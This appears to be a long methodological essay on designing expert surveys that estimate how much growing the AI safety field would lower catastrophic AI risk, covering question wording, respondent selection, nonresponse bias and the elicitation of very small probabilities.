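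How much new researchers achieve depends partly on how quickly they arrive. If 1,100 people arrived next month, they would need supervisors, projects and computing power that don't yet exist. Hazem cites figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which reports that applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of people who go on to do research grows only 1.25-fold. McAleese also expects that adding researchers could lower productivity per person, although the best researchers in a larger pool would tend to be better. Someone who imagines growth over several years can assume that the field trains more supervisors during that time.

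Respondents also need a schedule for when the researchers would be added, so that they can weigh the advantages of early and later work. Early work may be worth more, as a reader argued in the discussion of the 2015 calculator, but McAleese points out that researchers working later will know better which techniques the dangerous systems use and can experiment on similar models. The question also has to say that the growth is in addition to what people already expect. At 25% growth a year, the field doubles in about three years anyway, so "if the field doubled by 2030" might describe no change.

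### What the added people do, and who would have done it anyway

A respondent in Bensinger's survey explained the gap between their two answers, 20% and 50%, by saying that work on how companies deploy AI seemed very important but that they did not count it as technical research. Another might have given a higher first answer if "technical" had included philosophy and social science. A question about the whole field should therefore say how the new people are divided between kinds of work. The simplest assumption is that they are split in the same proportions as the present field. Respondents who imagine a wise planner assigning everyone to the most neglected problem will expect a larger effect, but a funder can't count on having such a planner.

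Where the added researchers come from also matters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the amount of work that OpenAI classed as safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety from other work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When someone moves from building more capable systems to working on safety, the company gains a safety researcher but loses a builder, and a respondent may count one of these effects or both.

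The one-person question raises a further problem, which career advisers call replaceability. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has saved fewer than 100 additional lives if another surgeon would otherwise have taken the job. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made this argument prominent when it started, but later gave it less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), partly because a skilled post often stays empty when a candidate turns it down. People in the effective altruism movement have added that the second-best applicant may be much weaker than the best, and that a runner-up who misses one post often does useful work in another. However, one employer reported that it lacked money and management capacity more than talented applicants, and an extra applicant adds little there.

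The doubling question avoids all this because it assumes that the field ends up twice as large. The one-person question can do the same by asking what happens if the field has one more person than it otherwise would. Asking what happens if "you take a job in AI safety" leaves respondents to guess about replacement, and the analyst won't know what they guessed. Suppose a respondent thinks an added researcher averts nine microdooms, but reports 2.7 after allowing for a 70% chance that someone else would have filled the post. If the analyst then applies Hazem's 30% adjustment, the estimate falls to 0.8 microdooms because both of them have discounted for replacement.

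### Why the form must accept a negative answer

Critics fear that safety research could raise the risk in ways other than making AI easier to commercialise. Published results can reveal how far others could push the technology. Companies can advertise their alignment work to look responsible and so avoid stricter rules, and the public may feel safer than it should. Safety concerns might also slow the most careful countries, letting the least careful take the lead. Work on today's models may crowd out research that would be more useful for much more capable ones.

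The usual reply is that safety research does far more to make AI safe than to speed it up. McAleese lists AI safety and governance among "robustly positive actions", along with differential technological development (advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones). We can use his rough figures to estimate how much acceleration would reverse the benefit. He estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about 1%, meaning one percentage point, since he expects about 50 years of work to bring a 50% risk close to zero.

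Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and the field at its expected size would remove one point of risk a year, or ten in total. If a doubled field removed two points a year, it would remove ten in five years, so it would do net harm only if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than five years. But if crowding and weaker ideas meant that the doubled field removed only 1.2 points a year, bringing AI forward by 20 months would cancel the gain. It seems implausible that a field this small would speed AI up by five years, but 20 months is harder to dismiss, especially if some of the new people work on making current products more reliable. Even the critic who complained about commercialisation thought theoretical work largely avoids the problem, so whether respondents say that added researchers would lower or raise the risk may depend on the kind of work they have in mind.

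Rethink Priorities' model has a separate setting for how much the probability of extinction rises if a project's effect is bad. The default for a small misalignment project is 30%. With the default 70% chance that any effect is good, a project is worth doing on average unless its harm when it backfires is more than 2.3 times its benefit when it helps. Users who disagree about a project can see whether they disagree about its chance of backfiring or about the size of the harm.

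A survey form that accepts only numbers from 0 to 100 leaves no way to answer that added researchers would raise the risk. A respondent might see a 60% chance that doubling the number of researchers lowers the risk by 5% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 5%. Their average is a 1% reduction. On this form they might well write 5%, the benefit if things go well. Someone sure of a 1% reduction has the same average, but a funder should treat the two differently. If the first respondent is right, finding out which projects backfire could be more useful than hiring more people. The form should therefore accept negative numbers and ask how likely the added researchers are to do harm.

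### What counts as a researcher when AI does part of the research

Until recently, a researcher-year was a fairly stable amount of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much of the company's research is now done by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, such as writing and testing code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main results. In October 2026, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from better agents.

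The average researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. What "one researcher" means is also changing quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values agent use at the prices outside customers pay. Two people who answer the same question six months apart may have very different researchers in mind.

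The effect of doubling the number of researchers depends on what limits the research. If the budget for agents is fixed, twice as many people share the same number of agents. Suppose one person's day of work is added to 5.7 days of agent work, for a total of 6.7 days. A second person raises the total to 7.7, an increase of only 15%. This assumes a day of agent activity is worth a day of human work, which may overstate what agents contribute, since OpenAI's researchers still complain about agents' judgment and "AI slop".

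Human judgment may instead be the main limit on progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. On that view, doubling the number of researchers could nearly double progress even if agents work most of the hours. OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could do safety research. Someone who expects this to succeed may think added researchers would matter a great deal for two years and hardly at all afterwards.

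The question therefore has to specify whether the added people come with agents and computing power, which are expensive. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Most safety researchers at universities and non-profits presumably have far less. A graduate who joins a group with a fixed computing budget adds less than one whose funder also pays for agents.

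### A model question

The question below doubles the headcount at every date, so future effort also doubles. It gives each added person the usual AI agents and computing power, because a doubling of people alone would mean something different every few months. The deadline is 2100, so the answers can be compared with those from the forecasting tournament that Hazem used. Anyone using the question should first try it on a few people and ask them to explain, in their own words, which two worlds they are comparing. Four researchers commented on Bensinger's wording beforehand, but his respondents still disagreed about what it meant.

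> **Compare two worlds.**
>
> In World A, the AI safety field grows as you now expect.
>
> World B is the same as World A until 1 January 2028, when an unexpected bequest begins to pay for additional AI safety researchers. Their number rises steadily for two years. From 1 January 2030 onwards, the field always has twice as many people as in World A on the same date.
>
> **(a)** In World A, what is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2100?
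>
> **(b)** How much lower or higher is the probability in World B, as a percentage of your answer to (a)? Write a minus sign for lower and a plus sign for higher. Zero is acceptable.
>
> **(c)** How likely is it that the additional people, on balance, raise the risk?
>
> **(d)** Did you have to depart from any of the notes? If so, which one, and what did you assume?
>
> **Notes**
>
> 1. *Catastrophe* means human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, that would not have happened without AI. Count it whether the AI acted against its operators' wishes or a small group used it to take control. Do not count a good future that could have been better.
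> 2. *Your answer to (a)* should allow for all the safety work you expect in World A, including work by companies, governments and AI agents.
> 3. *The AI safety field* means everyone whose main job is technical or governance work to prevent such a catastrophe, whoever employs them. Count part-time workers as fractions. Do not count AI agents.
> 4. Nobody learns anything new about AI from *the bequest* itself. Include any reactions by companies and governments to the larger field and its discoveries.
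> 5. *The additional people* are as able as those who join the field in World A at the same time. They come from outside AI development. Nobody who works on safety in World A loses a post or leaves the field because of them.
> 6. *Their work* is divided between technical research and governance as in World A, and their employers choose projects about as well.
> 7. Each additional person has as much use of *AI agents and computing power* as a comparable safety researcher in World A on the same date. The bequest pays for this, so nobody else in the field has less.
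> 8. Include any *harm* the additional work does, such as by speeding up AI, creating false confidence or displacing better research.
> 9. *Percentages in (b)* are shares of your answer to (a), not percentage points. A fall from 40% to 30% is −25%, and a rise from 40% to 50% is +25%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

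## Choosing whom to ask

Two groups can give very different answers to the same question about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was around 50%. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Small changes in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

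Choosing respondents is harder for the relative reduction than for the baseline risk, because the people who know most about safety research are the ones who do it. They know which projects stalled and what another team could take on. But most of them entered the field because they thought the risk was large and their work would reduce it. People who thought otherwise mostly went elsewhere, so a survey of the field misses them. Safety researchers also have salaries, grants and years of effort at stake. Even if they all answer honestly, their average estimate will probably be higher than that of equally well-informed people who never had to decide whether to enter the field. Outsiders don't have this bias, but few of them know the research well enough to judge what more of it would achieve.

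### What safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures may include the risk from other causes, such as nuclear war.

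The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, in which AI systems seize control against their makers' wishes, and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. The slight preference for putting fewer resources into misaligned AI came almost entirely from respondents who did not expect AI to be able to do over 90% of today's jobs until after 2032. Respondents could also choose, from 14 kinds of work, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

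Technical research would have ranked higher if safety leaders simply promoted it. However, the leaders of advocacy and policy groups also have an interest in the answer, and the organisers split some results by expected date of advanced AI but not by type of job. The ranking also doesn't show what respondents think a doubling would achieve. Someone who ranks governance first may still expect a great deal from a field that includes both governance and technical research.

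A critic on the EA Forum objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then reported that "leaders and key thinkers" agreed. Several widely read memos had argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power, and that topic then got the highest score. The critic guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

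An organiser accepted that the guest list leaned towards one outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Many attendees had probably answered before reading them, and attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent. The organiser did not have full data on which memos people had read before answering, so this part of the dispute was not resolved.

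Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point, since several camps care about existential risk and disagree about what to do. The commenter listed people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought two or three of these five camps were decently represented. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each camp's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would get a medium score.

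The critic also suspected that respondents had read "on the current margin" in two ways. Some may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where giving more to one problem means giving less to another, so some problem has to get a negative score. On the fixed-budget reading, −0.14 means that misaligned AI gets slightly too large a share of today's resources. Someone could believe that and still think extra researchers would help a lot. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that their scores mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. The bequest in the model question rules out the fixed-budget reading.

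### How much outsiders know

An organiser who worries that safety researchers have a stake in the answer could ask other AI researchers instead. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much such people know about safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

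People who knew these ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

Field's evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. One might expect a larger change if they had simply lacked information, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of that.

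His results by group bear more directly on the value of safety research. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But all three groups mostly disagreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, with averages between 1.9 and 2.3. This suggests that outsiders differ from safety researchers more about the size of the risk than about whether the work is worthwhile. It is only weak evidence, because the sample included at most ten safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

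### Who answered the 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to reach researchers outside the safety field. The team, led by AI Impacts, looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

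About 70% of respondents thought society should give safety research more priority than it does now. The definition of safety research was broad and included policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Respondents did not generally think work on the alignment problem was more valuable today than work on other problems in AI. Neither result is an estimate of how much the risk would fall if the field grew.

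Grace and colleagues did ask one question similar to the doubling question, but about AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half the researcher effort. So many answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question. If AI researchers struggle with this kind of question about their own field, they will probably find it harder to answer about safety.

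Critics have mostly attacked the response rate. One commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the results pointed out that some medical journals want response rates above 60%, and argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that large surveys of specialists usually get low response rates, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. Another team's survey of AI researchers, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), also used a neutrally worded invitation and got 6.2%. The 15% response rate is good by these standards, but the sample could still be unrepresentative.

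Comparing respondents with people who didn't reply is more informative. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought a lot gave 9%. AI Impacts therefore argues that the 5% median cannot be due to people replying out of concern about AI risk.

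Sceptics may still have stayed away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions because many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, which fits the figures on citations.

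A defender of the survey tried to work out how much such selection could matter. Suppose that people with a certain view are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, and that a share *s* of the replies express that view. Then

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If people with that view were three times as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 18%. The defender thought a factor of three was implausible because the invitation didn't mention risk. They considered 1.5 more realistic because the largest differences between demographic groups were about that size, and that factor would make the true share 31%.

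The median is more sensitive to who replies than this example suggests. In the question about the overall effect of advanced AI, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and the median was 5%. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 48% and the true median would be below 5%. There is no direct evidence that they were more likely to reply, and some selection may run the other way, since people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median risk, 10%.

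### How nonresponse can shift the answer

Nonresponse could distort answers to the doubling question even more, because people who think safety research is pointless have little reason to estimate its value. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers whose median estimate, if they all replied, would be a 1% relative reduction in risk. The table compares the replies under mild selection, where the most hopeful researchers are 1.5 times as likely to reply as the least hopeful, and strong selection, where they are three times as likely.

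| Relative reduction expected from a doubling | Researchers invited | Replies with mild selection | Replies with strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 36 | 24 |
| 1% | 300 | 42 | 36 |
| 5% | 250 | 40 | 50 |
| 20% | 150 | 27 | 36 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 145 | 146 |
| **Median answer** | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| **Mean answer** | 4.6% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

With strong selection, the median is five times too high. Both surveys have a response rate of about 15%, so the organiser could not tell from the rate which one was biased. The median jumps because people answer in round numbers and nobody gives a figure between 1% and 5%, while the mean changes more gradually. Inviting 100,000 people would not help if they replied in the same pattern, because the organiser would only get a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

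Paying people more may not help much either. The 2023 survey's organiser said an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate, though the critic found this hard to believe.

A small panel can limit the error from missing answers if nearly everyone accepts. If eight of ten invited experts answer, the median for all ten must lie between the third-lowest and sixth-lowest of the eight answers, however extreme the two missing ones are. But if only 150 of 1,000 answer, the missing 850 could put the median anywhere. For a question this demanding, persuading ten or fifteen people to take part is probably a better use of effort than emailing thousands, though the result then depends heavily on whom the organiser invites.

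### What each group could contribute

None of the obvious groups is both well informed about every part of the question and indifferent to the answer.

| Group | What they know | What they often lack | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Which problems lack people, and why past projects failed | Distance from the field; practice in forecasting | A high figure supports their funding and their choice of career |
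| Other machine learning researchers | How developers build AI systems and which safety methods they would adopt | Knowledge of safety research | A high figure could draw money from their own work or support rules that slow it |
| Trained forecasters | How to use probabilities and past frequencies | Knowledge of safety research; feedback on long-range forecasts | Little, apart from their reputation |
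| Funders | What past grants produced and which good proposals lack money | Candid accounts of failure from the people they fund | A high figure makes their past grants look wise |
| Economists of science | How research in other fields responded to more money and staff | Knowledge of AI, and of how research findings change the risk | Little, apart from attachment to their own models |

Safety researchers are hard to replace as judges of what a thousand more researchers would do, but it is less clear that they are the right people to judge whether companies would use the results. A machine learning researcher who builds commercial systems may know better which safety methods are too slow or expensive for a company to adopt.

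Forecasters can help check whether a panel's probabilities make sense, and they are less tied to the field. In the forecasting tournament that Hazem used, 42% of the domain experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the forecasters. The forecasters estimated a much lower risk of extinction from AI than the experts did, but when they divided 100 imaginary new researchers among several risks, they still gave AI the largest share. Someone can therefore think the baseline risk is low and still think more research is worthwhile.

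Economists of science could say how much a sudden doubling of staff usually raises a field's output, and how long it takes to train enough supervisors. They would have no special insight into how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. Funders can say whether the field has more good proposals than money, but grant applicants have reason to tell them that it does.

An organiser could also ask a mixed panel for the baseline risk, and ask people who know the research to estimate the relative reduction at several stated baselines, such as 1%, 10% and 50%. Safety researchers' high estimates of the risk would then not directly affect the estimated absolute reduction, although their optimism about the research still would.

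### Building a panel that others can judge

The organiser should first list the schools of thought and invite people from each. The five camps from the summit discussion are a useful start, but they omit researchers who think the whole concern is exaggerated and those who study AI's present harms. Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Each school could nominate one person who represents its usual view and one who often criticises it. The panel should also include former safety researchers, who know the work but no longer depend on it. Some may have left because they were disappointed, which could bias them against the work.

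Entry requirements can unintentionally exclude critics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the backgrounds of its 272 experts in unusual detail, which lets readers judge the panel for themselves. Almost 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced at least three substantive works. Among those who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. The panel is limited because someone who thinks AI risk is not worth working on will rarely have worked on it for two years. For the doubling question, the organiser could instead require demonstrated knowledge of safety research, which critics could show by having written a serious critique of it.

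The dispute over the summit memos shows why the organiser should record panel members' answers before and after they read the shared evidence. Readers can then see the size and direction of any change. The organiser should let critics choose some of the reading.

The organiser should also publish how many people from each school declined and why, with names where they agree. Dietterich, for example, declined because some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines better than people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. An organiser who hears such an objection during the invitations can still change the question. If most of the sceptics decline anyway, the organiser should say so beside the result. Invitations can succeed where the organiser has personal contacts, as when 38% replied to the survey in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*,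 but those contacts tend to share the organiser's views.

Finally, the results should appear separately for each group. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) does this for a survey from 2012 and 2013 on the long-run effects of human-level AI.

| Group | Response rate | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 43 | 18% |
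| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 29 | 8% |
| **All** | 31% | 170 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so participants knew who was asking. These participants were the most likely to reply, gave the highest probabilities and supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The overall mean of 18% therefore mostly reflects their views rather than those of the most cited researchers, who gave 8%.

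## Getting usable answers about very small probabilities

Even a well-chosen panel will struggle to say how much one researcher matters, because people are used to chances like one in three but almost never deal with ones this small. The nine microdooms per person in the earlier example come to one in 110,000, and the figure is near one in a million under less hopeful assumptions. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but treat it as much more likely than it is when asked to think about it.

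Practice at forecasting gives limited help with very small probabilities. Forecasters learn from their scores, and a common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose an event with a true chance of one in a million doesn't happen. A forecaster who said one in a million gets a penalty of 0.000000000001, and one who said one in a thousand gets 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second forecaster was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and it would take an enormous number of such questions to tell the two apart.

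### The tournament of 2022

Hazem used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for his baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests on matters such as foreign elections and the price of gold. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out that the researchers behind superforecasting wanted to help intelligence analysts, not to assess extreme risks, so they chose questions whose answers would soon be known.

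The tournament had four stages. Participants first gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then worked in teams made up of either experts or superforecasters, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

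The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. This is narrower than most definitions of AI catastrophe because it leaves out a loss of control that people survive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those who specialise in that risk.

| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
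|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, discussed these results in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He had thought that experts might simply give higher numbers for everything, but he changed his mind because the two groups agreed about natural causes (the last row). Their agreement on a probability as small as 0.004%, or one in 25,000, is mildly encouraging, although both groups may just have looked up the same published estimates. They also had a long record of asteroid impacts to start from, and there is no such record for AI extinction or for the effect of safety researchers.

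Within each group, answers about AI also differed by many orders of magnitude, which the medians don't show. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so track records don't yet show which group to trust. Karger said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that most of the evidence on forecasting methods comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%.

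### One in 15 million

The organisers asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the same extinction questions. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the experts and the superforecasters, and Karger at first thought the organisers might have learned nothing from the tournament that they couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

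The organisers then gave the same group a different form. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

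The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than before. If doubling the safety field removes 4% of the risk, then with a baseline of 2%, each of the 1,100 added researchers averts about 0.7 microdooms. That is about 7,000 times the 2015 calculator's suggested threshold for a worthwhile safety career, which is 1 in 10 billion. With a baseline of 1 in 30 million, each researcher reduces the risk by about 1 in 800 billion, roughly an eightieth of the threshold. For a funder who relied on this survey, the layout of the form would determine whether safety research seemed worth supporting.

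The lower figures are not more believable just because respondents had seen some real probabilities. One in 15 million for extinction from every cause is about 600 times lower than the tournament's median for natural causes alone. Very low answers also demand great confidence in one's own reasoning, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show with calculations about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. An expert who calculates a tiny probability is giving the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

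P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Someone's argument might imply a 1 in 30 million chance of human extinction from AI. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is about 300 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

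In a further survey, the organisers removed the rarest examples from the list and found that several respondents chose the lowest number on offer, whatever it was. Karger thought they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. He compared them with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. She and someone who answers 1 in 30 million may have much the same attitude to the risk.

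The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the "1 in X" format, because the new form introduced both together. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader expected the format to matter even with few examples, since people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. To this reader, one in a thousand feels like a high estimate, while 0.1% feels like a low one. Another reader suspected that the examples caused the drop, and proposed testing this by showing some people the rare events as percentages and others common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

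### Would experts be as easy to move?

The institute didn't try the new format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a drop of six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the format lowered experts' answers by only four orders of magnitude, their 3% would become three in a million.

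The employee's argument about experts is plausible for the baseline risk, which people in the field have discussed for years, but much weaker for the relative reduction. Few experts have had to say what doubling the safety field would achieve, and hardly any have a settled view on the effect of one person. On those questions they may be nearly as easy to influence as the public.

By the time of the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the institute had begun a large experiment on low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. It uses questions with known answers, such as the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone, to find which way of asking produces the most accurate answers. Some ways of asking had worked better than others among the first few hundred people, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. No full results appear to have been published since.

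He demonstrated the idea by asking his interviewer how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. One success is weak evidence that the method works. She also knew something about allergies and lightning, whereas a safety researcher has no comparable facts about how often one more colleague averts a catastrophe.

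Karger hopes to close part of this gap with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. The past frequency of lightning deaths is still useful for that question, but technology may change it. The institute also planned to test whether top forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001% without contradicting themselves, and whether they judge small probabilities correctly in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer.

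### Anchoring

An irrelevant number can shift people's estimates. In the best-known demonstration, described in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

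Psychologists have offered two main explanations. People may start from the number they have seen and adjust until they reach a value that seems acceptable, so they tend to stop too soon. Or the number may bring to mind facts that fit it, so that someone who has just considered 65% thinks of reasons why the true figure is high. Both effects should be stronger when a person knows little about the answer and many values seem acceptable.

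Experts' estimates can also shift toward a number they have just seen. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect and value a real house, after giving them information packs with different asking prices. Agents who saw a higher asking price gave higher valuations. The effect was almost as large as it was for business students, although the agents tended to deny that the price had influenced them. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice loaded to total 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 proposed an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled 9 proposed about eight.

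These shifts are less than twofold, far smaller than the fall in the public survey. But estate agents know roughly what houses cost and judges know what sentences are usual, while respondents to a question about added safety researchers have no such range to limit their answers.

Published figures are the most obvious anchors. Anyone who has used Hazem's calculator has seen the 5% that he copied from a forum comment. The tournament's organisers supplied background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. One critic wondered whether it was a coincidence that the experts' median was close to that figure. A participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected that many people had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme "doomer" position and had not wanted to go above it. However, the superforecasters had the same list and settled on 0.38%, so the list can't explain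 everything.

The response scale also anchors answers. On a slider marked in whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, or 10,000 microdooms. A respondent who thinks one researcher averts nine microdooms would have to choose between zero and an answer more than 1,000 times too high. Even with a blank box, a percentage sign can steer respondents toward numbers that are easy to write as percentages.

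The order of the questions can have the same effect. Someone who has just given a baseline risk of 25% has that number in mind when estimating the relative reduction. If the one-person question comes first and the respondent writes "one in a million" to mean "hardly any", they may feel obliged to keep later answers consistent with it, including the more important one about 1,100 people. One in a million for each of 1,100 people adds up to 0.11 percentage points, a relative reduction of less than 0.5% from a 25% baseline.

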